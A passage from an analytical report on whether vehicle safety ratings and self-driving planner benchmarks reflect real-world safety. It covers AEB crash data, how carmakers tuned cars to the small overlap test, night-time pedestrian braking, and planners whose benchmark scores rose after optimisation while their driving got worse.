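The conclusion would fail only if at least a third of rear-end crashes matched the old test in both layout and speed, which is more than ten times Kidd's estimate. Track tests also support it directly. In *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), AAA, the American motoring association, tested three SUVs from the 2017 and 2018 model years. The SUVs avoided a stationary dummy car in 73 percent of runs at 12 mph and 47 percent at 25 mph. At 35 mph, 10 mph above the top speed in the IIHS test, they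 still avoided it in 33 percent.

The largest set of crash records comes from PARTS, a partnership in which car makers and the federal road-safety regulator pool their data. It linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (PARTS, 2025) found 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes among vehicles with AEB. The reduction grew from 46 percent for the 2015 to 2017 model years to 52 percent for 2021 to 2023. PARTS knew whether each vehicle was built with AEB but not whether the driver had it switched on. It also counted crashes without regard to severity, so a car that AEB slowed from 50 mph to 10 before impact counted the same as one that never braked.

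Automatic emergency braking (AEB) improved far more in track tests than on the road over roughly the same years. In AAA's tests across three speeds, the older SUVs avoided 51 percent of collisions and the 2024 versions avoided all of them. According to PARTS's figures, for every 100 road crashes that would have happened without AEB, the number that still happened with it fell from 54 to 48, a drop of about 11 percent.

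These two results are not directly comparable. AAA tested very few cars, and the older ones had been driven between 72,000 and 113,000 miles while the newer ones had been driven at most about 4,000, so wear may account for some of the difference. But one would expect a gap like this if the remaining crashes happen mostly in conditions that the track doesn't reproduce.

Speed is one such condition. AAA tested four cars at 45 mph that had avoided collisions at lower speeds, and three still avoided the dummy. At 55 mph none did, despite their perfect record at 35 mph. With the same braking force, stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs about two and a half times as much room to stop from 55 mph as from 35, and its sensors have to recognise the obstacle from further away.

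### The crashes that remain

Researchers can also find a system's weak spots by looking at the crashes it failed to prevent. Suppose cars without automatic emergency braking (AEB) have 100 rear-end crashes, 90 on dry roads and 10 on snow. If AEB prevents half of the crashes on dry roads and a fifth of those on snow, 45 and 8 remain, and snow's share rises from 10 to about 15 percent. The share rises because AEB helped less on snow, not because it made driving there more dangerous.

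*Are front crash prevention systems less effective at preventing rear-end crashes* (Cicchino and Kidd, 2023) summarises a 2019 IIHS study that applied this reasoning. Crashes of cars with AEB were more likely than crashes of cars without it to happen on snowy or icy roads, where the speed limit was 70 mph or more, or when one of the vehicles was turning. When cars with AEB crashed, the odds that they had hit something other than an ordinary passenger vehicle, usually a truck or a motorcycle, were also 61 percent higher than for cars without it.

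Shares like these show where AEB does relatively badly but not how many crashes it prevents. To measure that, Cicchino and Kidd collected more than 160,000 rear-end crashes from 18 states and compared crash rates per registered vehicle. They included only versions of each model on which AEB and collision warnings were either standard or unavailable, so they knew which cars had them. After adjusting for state, year and type of vehicle, they found that vehicles with the systems had 53 percent fewer crashes into other passenger vehicles, 38 percent fewer into medium and heavy trucks and 41 percent fewer into motorcycles. If the systems had worked as well for trucks and motorcycles as for cars, they could have prevented about 6,000 more crashes a year.

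The reductions were somewhat larger for crashes with injuries, probably because braking too late to prevent a crash still makes it less violent. For fatal and serious crashes, the estimated reductions were 51 percent for passenger vehicles, 49 percent for trucks and 62 percent for motorcycles, but the differences were not statistically significant. The motorcycle figure is based on only 14 serious crashes by cars with the systems and 52 by cars without. The records show that AEB prevents a smaller share of crashes overall with trucks and motorcycles than with passenger vehicles, but there is not enough evidence to tell whether this is also true of fatal and serious crashes.

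### Tuned for cars, or harder to detect?

Cicchino and Kidd suspect that testing contributed to the gap. Most test programmes began with a single target shaped like the back of a car, which they think encouraged manufacturers to optimise for cars.

But manufacturers had another reason to put cars first. When a passenger vehicle rear-ends something, it hits another passenger vehicle 97 percent of the time, so an engineer trying to prevent as many crashes as possible would have started with cars even without any influence from IIHS.

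AEB may also have more trouble with trucks and motorcycles. A motorcycle gives cameras and radar less to detect. Trucks cover a larger share of their miles on interstate highways than cars do, so cars tend to approach them from behind at higher speeds, where AEB works less well. Cicchino and Kidd acknowledge that their analysis cannot separate how much of the problem with trucks comes from failing to recognise them and how much comes from speed.

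Studies of this kind also can't show whether AEB helps less with trucks and motorcycles because makers tuned it to the IIHS car-only test or because those vehicles are harder for it to handle. All the cars with AEB in these records were on sale while IIHS was running that test, so there is no comparison group whose makers built AEB without a rating to aim for. There is also no record of how this difference in benefit changed over time.

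Track tests can remove the difference in traffic. In *The effectiveness of forward collision warning systems*, Kidd, Anctil and Charlebois (2024) drove five cars with the top rating in the old IIHS test towards stationary vehicles and dummies of many types, always at 31, 37 or 43 mph. As in the original test, the targets were in the centre of the lane. The cars still gave fewer and later warnings for trucks and motorcycles than for the standard dummy car, so high speeds on interstates cannot be the whole explanation. According to IIHS, the cars warned in fewer than 8 out of 10 runs with a school bus, a fire truck, a tractor trailer and a van trailer, compared with about 9 out of 10 for the dummy car.

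Physical difficulty is a less likely explanation for the result with large vehicles than for the result with motorcycles. Kidd said that very large vehicles are presumably easier to detect, but their dimensions seem to confuse the software. If he is right, developers probably trained the software too little on these vehicles. They might have done so because of the rating or because trucks are only a small share of the vehicles that cars hit.

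The same tests do rule out one crude form of tuning, in which engineers teach a system to recognise the dummy in particular. A car tuned this way should warn less often for real vehicles, but the results for a real BMW X5, Nissan Altima and Ford F-250 pickup were statistically equivalent to those for the dummy. Kidd and his colleagues measured warnings, not braking, and their standard for equivalence was loose, allowing a difference of up to 20 percentage points in how often the cars warned. Dummies from different suppliers were not always equivalent, even when they represented the same kind of vehicle, so a car's score may depend slightly on which supplier's dummy the tester uses.

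### A crash test with an untested side

To isolate tuning, researchers would ideally compare two nearly identical situations, only one of which counts towards the rating. AEB tests have not provided such a pair, but an IIHS crash test did. That test concerned the structure of cars rather than automation, so it is evidence of how manufacturers respond to a rating, not of how software behaves.

In 2012 IIHS introduced the small overlap test, in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with only a quarter of its width. The test resembles a crash in which the front corner of a car hits a tree or a pole, and the impact largely bypasses the car's main front structure. IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side. Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and almost three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

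IIHS next crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings (*Small overlap gap*, 2016). Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating on that side. Three would have rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open. In a Nissan Rogue, the difference was 10 inches, and the door hinge pillar tore off completely.

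Some of this might be because cars are not perfectly symmetrical. The structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's footwell, and the passenger's footwell has no equivalent. IIHS accepts this and adds that the small differences in the Tucson and the Honda CR-V could be normal variation between tests. Differences of 10 and 13 inches are much harder to explain that way, particularly as the RAV4 and the Rogue were the two cars whose structures visibly differed from side to side.

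A second check supports the tuning explanation. IIHS also ran its older moderate overlap test, in which 40 percent of the car's width hits the barrier, on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4. Both would have earned good ratings. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, noted that many models are sold worldwide and also face moderate overlap tests on the driver's side in right-hand-drive countries, which is the passenger's side in the US. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test. The RAV4 therefore protected both sides in the moderate overlap crash, which was tested on both sides, but only the driver's side in the small overlap crash. Two cars make a small control group, but their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that passenger's sides are inherently weaker.

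Passengers may have gained less protection than drivers, but the study doesn't show that the rating made them less safe than before. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly, and a car on the road always has a driver but not always a passenger.

IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compared driver deaths per police-reported frontal crash for 2012 to 2020. After adjusting for vehicle type and weight and for who was driving, drivers of cars with a good rating were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars with a poor one. The risk was 11 percent lower with an acceptable rating and 5 percent lower with a marginal one. The databases did not identify small overlap crashes, so the comparison includes many crashes that the test was not meant to represent, and the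 benefit in small overlap crashes is probably larger. Some of the measured benefit may also come from other improvements that manufacturers made while strengthening their cars for this test.

IIHS later added a rating for the passenger's side, and by 2023 nearly every vehicle it tested earned a good rating on both sides, so manufacturers evidently could protect passengers once the rating covered them.

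### Pedestrians at night

Many cars also have pedestrian AEB, which brakes for people, but estimates of its benefit vary considerably. Earlier IIHS research estimated a 27 percent reduction in pedestrian crashes, while PARTS found a 9 percent reduction in single-vehicle frontal crashes with people outside vehicles. Differences in the vehicles studied, which crashes counted as relevant and the adjustments made might explain the gap. Crash records are closer to operational risk than track scores are, but their results also depend on how analysts sort and compare the crashes.

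The average also hides differences between conditions. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that pedestrian automatic emergency braking was associated with about a third fewer crashes on roads with speed limits up to 35 mph, but made no difference where the limit was 50 mph or more. The effect was negligible on dark roads, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

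The same article describes an experiment that varied the dummy's clothing. In the standard IIHS pedestrian test, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. For the experiment, IIHS researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. They dressed it in black, in white, in a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, like those on road workers' clothing. They ran the tests with no road lighting, with 10 lux at the crosswalk, and with 20 lux, the level federal guidance recommends.

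A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run except one. A Honda CR-V hit it in 84 percent of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent. The average speed reductions with low-beam headlights were:

| Car | Road lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
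| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed at all for the reflective strips, which make a walking person much easier for a human driver to recognise. IIHS had given the CR-V its second-highest rating for avoiding pedestrians at night. (It had not rated the CX-5 at night, and the Forester had the highest rating.)

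With its low beams on, the CR-V did badly even when the dummy wore black, and it did best when the dummy wore white, so the results don't really suggest that Honda had tuned its system to the standard dummy's dark clothes. IIHS doesn't know why the two systems failed to respond to the strips. The experiment does demonstrate a mismatch, since a good rating did not carry over to clothing that the test had left out.

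Braking also did not improve consistently with more light. As light increased, the CX-5 became much better at stopping for a dummy in black but slightly worse at stopping for one in white. The CR-V shed 95 percent of its speed for the white clothing at 10 lux but only 62 percent at 20 lux. A tester who had tried only the darkest and brightest settings could not have reliably predicted the results in between, which is a problem for any fixed list of scenarios that uses a few tested points to represent similar untested conditions.

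Even so, night-time performance has improved. In AAA's tests, cars with pedestrian AEB avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60 percent in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, an article from the association of American state highway officials. The 2025 tests used four cars at 25 mph and a robotic adult dummy. AAA also tested high-visibility clothing, with effects ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. IIHS says manufacturers have been working on the problem in response to its ratings, which now emphasise performance at night.

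### The harder test

The test that replaced the old AEB test in 2024 runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph and adds motorcycle and semitrailer targets. The offset side is chosen at random, so a manufacturer can't earn extra points by preparing for only one side. This addresses the weakness that the small overlap test had exposed.

Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported that of the first ten small SUVs rated, one was good (the Subaru Forester), two were acceptable, three marginal and four poor. By February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles had good or acceptable ratings. IIHS (2026) reported the same for more than 70 percent of the 85 vehicles it had tested from the 2025 model year, and more than 77 percent of those tested so far from 2026. The later groups included other kinds of vehicles, so some of the rise may reflect which ones IIHS tested. But the Mazda CX-5, one of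 the SUVs that failed in 2024, did improve. IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* gives the redesigned 2026 model a good rating, up from poor for the 2025 model.

This helps separate the two explanations for the weaker performance with motorcycles. In the tests up to February 2025, all the cars with poor ratings hit the dummy motorcycle at 31 mph when it stood in the centre of the lane. The cars with good ratings stopped in time in most of the motorcycle runs. Motorcycles may be harder to detect than cars, but the technology of the time could clearly brake for them. The speed of the improvement suggests that manufacturers had put less effort into motorcycles when nobody was rating them on it. It might also mean that they have now tuned their systems to dummy motorcycles, and only records of real crashes can settle whether they have.

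IIHS's scoring gives carmakers a stronger incentive to make cars brake for motorcycles than to make them warn of trailers. A car that performed perfectly except that it never braked for the motorcycle would earn 36 points (24 with the dummy car, 6 for trailer warnings and 6 for motorcycle warnings), one short of an acceptable rating. A car that failed only to give a timely warning of the trailer would lose 6 points, score 48 and still rate acceptable.

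Allocating points by deaths would give a different balance. According to IIHS, rear-end crashes with semitrailers kill more than 400 people a year in the United States, while more than 200 motorcyclists die when other vehicles hit them from behind. The motorcycle tests nevertheless carry four times as many points as the trailer tests, partly for the practical reason that nobody wants to let a car hit a real trailer. Importance weighting could give the trailer warnings a larger share of the score, but it could not show whether the car would have braked. Points need not match deaths exactly if their purpose is to push manufacturers towards the improvements most within reach.

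The new test may represent fewer fatal crashes than IIHS estimates. IIHS states in the protocol that the higher speeds and additional targets make testing relevant to 36 percent of police-reported rear-end crashes and 43 percent of fatal ones. The second figure appears to be the sum of Kidd's 32 percent for trucks and 11 percent for motorcycles, which includes crashes at every speed. When IIHS first proposed testing at up to 45 mph, it calculated that only 12 percent of fatal rear-end crashes happen at or below that speed in the tested layout. A car that recognises a stopped truck at 43 mph may well recognise one at 65 mph, but AAA's results at 55 mph are a reason not to assume that it will stop.

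The acceptable grade also allows serious failures. All the acceptable-rated cars in the February 2025 results hit the dummy motorcycle in the 43-mph runs, some at more than 25 mph. An acceptable rating meets this part of the 2026 requirements for Top Safety Pick+, IIHS's highest award.

The test conditions remain close to ideal. The protocol requires a dry road, daylight, a sun that is not too low, new tyres and 13 stops to warm up the brakes before the first run. In crash data that AAA collected for 2016 to 2020, only 45 percent of deaths in rear-end crashes between two passenger vehicles occurred in daylight. The target never moves, so the test doesn't include a vehicle that cuts in ahead or slows down in the middle of a turn.

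The test leaves out other kinds of crash. AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Performance in the Context of Common Crash Scenarios* describes trials of four popular 2022 models. The cars avoided a stationary dummy car in 17 of 20 runs at 30 mph and in 6 of 20 at 40 mph. AAA then tested two intersection scenarios, one in which the car and a moving target met at right angles and another in which the car turned left in front of oncoming traffic. Every intersection run ended in a collision, and the braking systems did not lessen the impact in any of them.

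Manufacturers had not necessarily designed AEB for intersections, so this finding partly reflects the limits of the product. But crashes of those two types caused 43 percent of the injuries in AAA's data, compared with 36 percent for rear-end crashes. AAA argues that testers should start from the crashes that happen on the road, and not design tests only around what systems can already do. The early IIHS test was close to being designed that second way, understandably, because its first aim was to get working systems into cars.

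Some other testers are moving in the same direction as IIHS. Cicchino and Kidd note that the European and Australasian rating programmes, Euro NCAP and ANCAP, have added motorcycle targets. American regulators have gone further on speed. According to AAA's 2024 description of the federal rule, new passenger cars will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph from 2029. In AAA's own tests that year, no car avoided the vehicle ahead at 55 mph.

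It will take longer to collect enough crash records to check the new ratings. IIHS started the small overlap test in 2012 and published its study of driver deaths in 2023, by which time nearly every new car had a good rating.

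## Driving software: experiments on research benchmarks

Outsiders can see a finished car's rating but not what the engineers did to earn it. Research software for self-driving is easier to study because researchers often publish versions of a program from before and after they optimised it for a benchmark, and others can run both on the same scenarios.

Most of these benchmarks test the *planner*, the part of the software that decides where the car should go. It produces a path, usually a list of positions for the next few seconds. Some planners work from camera images, while others get the exact positions of nearby vehicles from a simulator. Researchers can score the path itself (open-loop), or they can score how a simulated car drives as it follows the path and the planner keeps updating it (closed-loop).

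### Distance from the human driver's path

The usual open-loop score used to be the distance between the path a human drove in a recording and the path the planner proposed from the same moment. On nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 recorded scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore, researchers measured this up to 3 seconds ahead. They also checked whether the proposed path would have hit anything.

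*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a small neural network that had no information about anything outside the car. Its input was 21 numbers representing the car's recent positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres. VAD-Base, the best of the compared planners that perceived their surroundings, averaged 0.37 metres, and UniAD, another well-known planner, averaged 1.03.

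A car going straight at 10 metres per second will probably be about 10 metres further on a second later, and most of the driving in nuScenes is nearly straight. The command also contained information about the car's future path, because Zhai and colleagues followed common practice and derived it from where the human driver went in the next 3 seconds.

The small network's paths led to collisions in 0.19 percent of samples, compared with 0.14 percent for VAD-Base. But that is a difference of only two or three samples out of 4,819, and the collision check was crude. It divided the scene into squares half a metre wide, and at that resolution about 2 percent of the human drivers' own paths counted as crashes. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports a similar result, and adds that only planners that also received data on the car's own motion matched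 such a network.

Zhai and colleagues called their network an "impractical toy" and did not test how it would drive. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, did test a similar network in closed loop. They used nuPlan, a simulator that builds 15-second scenarios from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. For comparison they used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule more than twenty years old that keeps a car in the middle of its lane and sets its acceleration as

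dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the distance to the vehicle ahead, s* the safe distance and a the maximum acceleration. The exponent δ sets how sharply the car eases off as it nears its target speed.

All scores below run from 0 to 100. In reactive traffic, other vehicles respond to the car, and in replayed traffic, they repeat their recorded movements.

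| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic | Closed-loop score, replayed traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network given only the car's current motion | 69 | 51 | 50 |
| Network also given past motion and the lane to follow | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| IDM | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| IDM with a tenth of the acceleration | 48 | 54 | 66 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 92 | 93 |

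The network copied the human's choice of lane, but its small errors built up once it was driving, and in one example it left the road. IDM sometimes chose a different lane from the human, which lowered its open-loop score, but it stayed on the road. Cutting IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth of its original value raised its open-loop score by 10 points but lowered its closed-loop score in reactive traffic by 23, so adjusting that setting to improve the open-loop score would have made the car drive worse.

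The last two rows show how to raise the open-loop score without changing the driving. PDM-Closed, which Dauner and colleagues built on top of IDM, drove very well but scored only 42 in open loop. Its plans covered 8 seconds, but nuPlan's controller used only the first 2 seconds of each plan before the next one arrived. Dauner and colleagues kept those 2 seconds and trained a network to make the remaining 6 look more like human driving. The open-loop score doubled, even though the car never executed the changed part. A preliminary version of this planner won nuPlan's 2023 challenge, which required high open-loop and closed-loop scores.

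The closed-loop scores also have problems. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan results, warns that the simulated traffic follows a rule similar to IDM, perhaps giving IDM an unfair advantage. That can't be the main reason for IDM's closed-loop score, since it scored about as well in replayed traffic. PDM-Closed chooses among 15 candidate paths using a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's scoring, so part of its score of 92 comes from optimising for the closed-loop score.

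Path error may be more informative when the driving is harder to predict. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five planners on more varied scenarios, and the small network that received only the vehicle's own motion as input had both the largest path error and the worst closed-loop driving. Extrapolating from that motion works less well when human drivers often turn, brake and give way.

Even when test scenarios are varied, path error can be a poor guide to collision risk. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, retrained two planners, UniAD and SparseDrive, on 100 artificial emergencies, such as a vehicle approaching head-on, each paired with a safe response. On 20 new emergencies, UniAD's path error at 3 seconds, measured against the reference path, fell from 16.77 to 1.99 metres. But in 2,000 closed-loop runs on a separate test with vehicles on a collision course, its collision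 rate fell only from 66.7 to 65.2 percent. SparseDrive's path error rose slightly, from 1.97 to 2.39 metres, while its collision rate fell from 52.7 to 28.2 percent. An emergency often has more than one safe response, so a planner that avoids a crash by swerving will get a large path error if the reference response was to brake.

Theocharous and colleagues trained SparseDrive for five rounds but reported the second-round version because its closed-loop results worsened after that. If they chose the round using the same test they reported, the improvement is slightly overstated, but luck in choosing among five versions could hardly explain a 24-point drop.

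The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu et al., 2026) concludes that distance scores alone provide limited evidence of safe driving.

### The NAVSIM score

Researchers now compare camera-based planners mainly on NAVSIM, which scores the consequences of a plan instead of its distance from the human path. The planner makes one 4-second plan from a recorded moment. A simulated controller steers a simplified car along that plan while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The score is

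Score = N × D × (5P + 5T + 2C) / 12

N is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 0 if it causes a collision with another road user. D is 1 if the car stays in the drivable area and 0 if it leaves. If either N or D is 0, the whole score is 0. P measures progress along the route, T measures whether the car keeps enough time between itself and a possible collision, and C measures whether its motion is comfortable.

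A plan scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.92 if it passes both gates, makes 80 percent of the possible progress and gets full marks for T and C. It scores 0.75 if it makes half as much progress, and 0 if it leaves the road.

NAVSIM is still an open-loop test, because the planner never has to continue from the position its own plan produced. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether NAVSIM scores predict closed-loop driving. It collects published scores for planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Eight planners had complete data.

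The NAVSIM and Bench2Drive rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. The progress term of the NAVSIM score had a correlation of 0.83 with the Bench2Drive score, but the collision term had a correlation of only 0.45. For comparison, Wang and colleagues found no reliable relation between path error and closed-loop driving performance across seven planners. UniAD had the smallest path error of the seven but the second-worst driving score.

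Eight planners are too few to establish that progress predicts closed-loop driving better than collisions do. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.90, and from about −0.4 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.45. All eight planners also had collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, which leaves little difference to rank them by, while their progress scores ranged from 78.7 to 91.3.

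The overall correlation also depends partly on the weaker planners, which came last in both rankings. Among the five planners with the highest NAVSIM scores, the rank correlation in the same data is only 0.6. Developers choosing between leading planners would be relying on that weaker correlation, although five planners are too few to estimate it reliably.

### What the driving simulator rewards

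Wang and colleagues compared NAVSIM with another simulation benchmark, Bench2Drive, not with crashes. Bench2Drive's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation, then averaged over routes. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. Because the score starts from route completion, a planner that makes good progress on NAVSIM should also do well on Bench2Drive.

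CARLA's standard rules also multiply the score by 0.7 for driving too slowly. Wang and colleagues cite this penalty to explain why SafeDrive, a cautious planner with the best collision score of the eight, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. But they also write that the Bench2Drive rules used for these figures report slow driving separately and relax the time limit, so the penalty may not be the reason. The choice of rules still affects scores. Hydra-NeXt, another of the planners, scored 65.9 under CARLA's rules and 73.9 under Bench2Drive's.

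Multiplying route completion by penalties can reward stopping early. Suppose a car has driven 80 percent of a route without a violation and would run a red light and hit a vehicle on the rest. Completing the route would score 100 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 points, while stopping would score 80, or 56 if the simulator applied a further factor of 0.7 for running out of time. A developer could therefore raise the average score by making the car stop before the difficult part. Stopping may be safer on a quiet street, but not on a motorway. Bench2Drive also reports the share of routes completed without a violation, and neither drive would count towards that share.

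### Wrong-way driving with the same score

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared planners before and after optimisation for such scores. The earlier versions mostly used *imitation learning*, learning to copy recorded human driving. The later ones mostly used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the terms of the benchmark score. Zhu and colleagues also looked for changes in driving that the NAVSIM score does not measure.

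Zhu and colleagues first examined an omission in NAVSIM's scoring. NAVSIM records whether a car drives in the correct direction, but the original score gives this term a weight of zero. They took paths that followed the route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres without changing the speed. They kept the pairs of original and shifted paths in which both passed the collision and road gates, scored the same on time-to-collision and comfort, and made almost equal progress. This left 42 pairs across 37 scenes.

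Zhu and colleagues verified on the map that the wrong-way paths went an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic. The average scores of the two groups differed by 0.00002. When the researchers made direction a gate, like collisions, the wrong-way paths scored 0.80 lower.

Those pairs show an initial mismatch, since the weight was zero before anyone optimised for the score. The trained planners provide evidence about tuning. The score of the smaller version of ReCogDrive, a camera-based planner, rose from 0.863 after imitation learning to 0.905 after reinforcement learning, while its direction compliance fell from 0.980 to 0.967 and its lane-keeping rate fell from 0.860 to 0.802. The larger version changed in the same ways, but by less.

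The fall in direction compliance is small, and ReCogDrive may have become safer overall. NAVSIM's second version uses a scoring formula that multiplies the score by direction compliance and adds lane keeping. Under that formula, the smaller ReCogDrive model's score still rose, from 0.834 to 0.854. In the second version's full test, which also includes artificial starting positions, the model's score fell by 0.008, too little to distinguish from no change.

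TOAD, a method that searches for higher-scoring paths without retraining the planner, shows the effect of optimisation more directly. In one round of search on difficult scenes, with direction left out of the target, direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91 for the path with the highest predicted score, while its actual NAVSIM score rose by 0.008. Average compliance rose very slightly with a version of TOAD that included direction in its target, as one would expect if the omission caused the fall, although the two versions also differed in other ways.

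### Thresholds and tracking

Including a term in a score does not help much if nearly every plan gets full marks for it. NAVSIM's comfort term is pass or fail, so a gentle plan and a jerky one get the same comfort score if both stay within the limits. Only 410 of 291,504 evaluations failed.

Zhu and colleagues looked for this effect in Plan-R1, a planner trained on nuPlan scenarios. After reinforcement learning, its closed-loop score in reactive traffic rose from 0.810 to 0.877, and it left the drivable area less often. Its average peak forward jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, also rose by about a quarter, while the comfort term in the score fell by less than 0.01. Most passengers would probably accept a somewhat rougher ride to stay on the road, but measuring jerk on a continuous scale lets developers see the trade-off.

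Finer scoring made little difference in another case. Zhu and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail term with each of three continuous alternatives and rescored the plans of two versions of the DiffusionDrive planner. The newer version still scored higher each time.

The score can also fail to reflect changes in the planned path, because NAVSIM scores the motion of a simulated car after a controller has converted the path into that motion and smoothed it. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in the smaller ReCogDrive's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but in the simulated car's forward motion it rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². Zhu and colleagues also smoothed the zigzag plans of the newer DiffusionDrive by averaging neighbouring positions. This removed at least 70 percent of the variation in heading but changed the average score by less than 0.01.

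A controller that smooths rough plans is useful, and Zhu and colleagues don't count it as a fault in the benchmark. But when the controller smooths a plan, a high score reflects the planner and controller together.

### Gains that reversed

Zhu and colleagues then let the planners drive in WorldEngine, a simulator that redraws the camera view from the car's current position. They used 288 scenes selected because an earlier planner had failed in them. Each run lasted 4 seconds, and the planner made a new plan every half second.

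Every planner ran in two settings. With *tracking*, a controller steered the simulated car along each plan, as in NAVSIM. With *playback*, the simulator moved the car to the exact position planned for half a second later. Each planner's first plan was the same in both settings. The table shows average scores before and after optimisation.

| Planner | Tracking, before | Tracking, after | Change | Playback, before | Playback, after | Change |
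| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 0.580 | 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 | 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 0.628 | 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 | 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 | 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 | 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 | 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 | 0.672 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | 0.843 | 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 | 0.854 | +0.093 |

With tracking, reinforcement learning cut the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27, but with playback it raised the number from 26 to 111. A researcher who used only one setting would have reported either a large improvement or a large deterioration.

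Qwen-Drive went wrong under playback because its optimised planner kept revising its planned speed upward. In an earlier set of runs, 83 percent of this planner's plans had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But a new plan replaced each one after half a second, before the slowing began, and usually set a higher speed than the last plan had predicted for the same moment. All seven revisions were upward in 196 of 287 scenes, compared with one scene for the imitation version. In one scene the car accelerated from 18 to 62 km/h in 4 seconds and left the road at a junction.

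The reversal seems to require repeated replanning. When Zhu and colleagues had Qwen-Drive's optimised version carry out its first plan without replanning, switching from tracking to playback changed the score by only 0.005.

Neither setting reproduces a real car. Playback puts the car exactly where the plan says, which no real car can do, and tracking uses a simplified model of how a car moves. The imitation versions of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive did better with playback than with tracking, so playback isn't simply a harder test.

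### NoRD and what might explain it

NoRD improved in both settings. Its developers used the NAVSIM score as the reward, as ReCogDrive's did. Its score on the ordinary NAVSIM test rose from 0.738 to 0.846, the largest gain among the planners in the study. Its direction compliance rose from 0.946 to 0.963, even though direction did not count toward the reward. It also kept to its lane more often and planned smoother paths. Its score on the full test in NAVSIM's second version rose from 0.178 to 0.257.

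The gain came mostly from avoiding simulated crashes and road departures, which is what a safety benchmark should encourage. After training, NoRD passed the collision and road gates in 92.3 percent of scenes, up from 81.7 percent. Average progress among the plans that passed was almost unchanged.

NoRD also started with a lower score than the others, so it may have had more errors left whose correction helped in both settings. This would fit the theoretical result that optimising a proxy often helps at first. Its final score of 0.846 was still below the 0.863 that ReCogDrive had before reinforcement learning. But a low starting score can't fully explain improvement in both settings, because TOAD also improved in both, and it had the highest starting score with tracking and the second highest with playback.

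The design of the two systems might explain it. NoRD can choose only from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving, and TOAD's search penalizes discomfort and departures from the original plans. Zhu and colleagues mention these features as possible explanations but do not claim that the features protected the planners. Testing whether they did would require comparing versions with and without each constraint.

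In discussing the reversals, Zhu and colleagues also do not claim that training taught the planners to exploit the controller, or that any particular motion smoothed out by the controller caused the later failures. ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive also got worse in reactive traffic in an earlier set of playback runs, but the researchers compared tracking with playback only in replayed traffic. They also do not claim that the results carry over to real roads.

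The comparison also can't fully separate the effect of the target from that of the training method. The optimised planners were trained with a different method as well as a new objective, and Qwen-Drive's reward included a term for staying close to the human path. A stricter experiment would train copies of the same planner with the same method for the same length of time, some on the benchmark score and others on a different reward.

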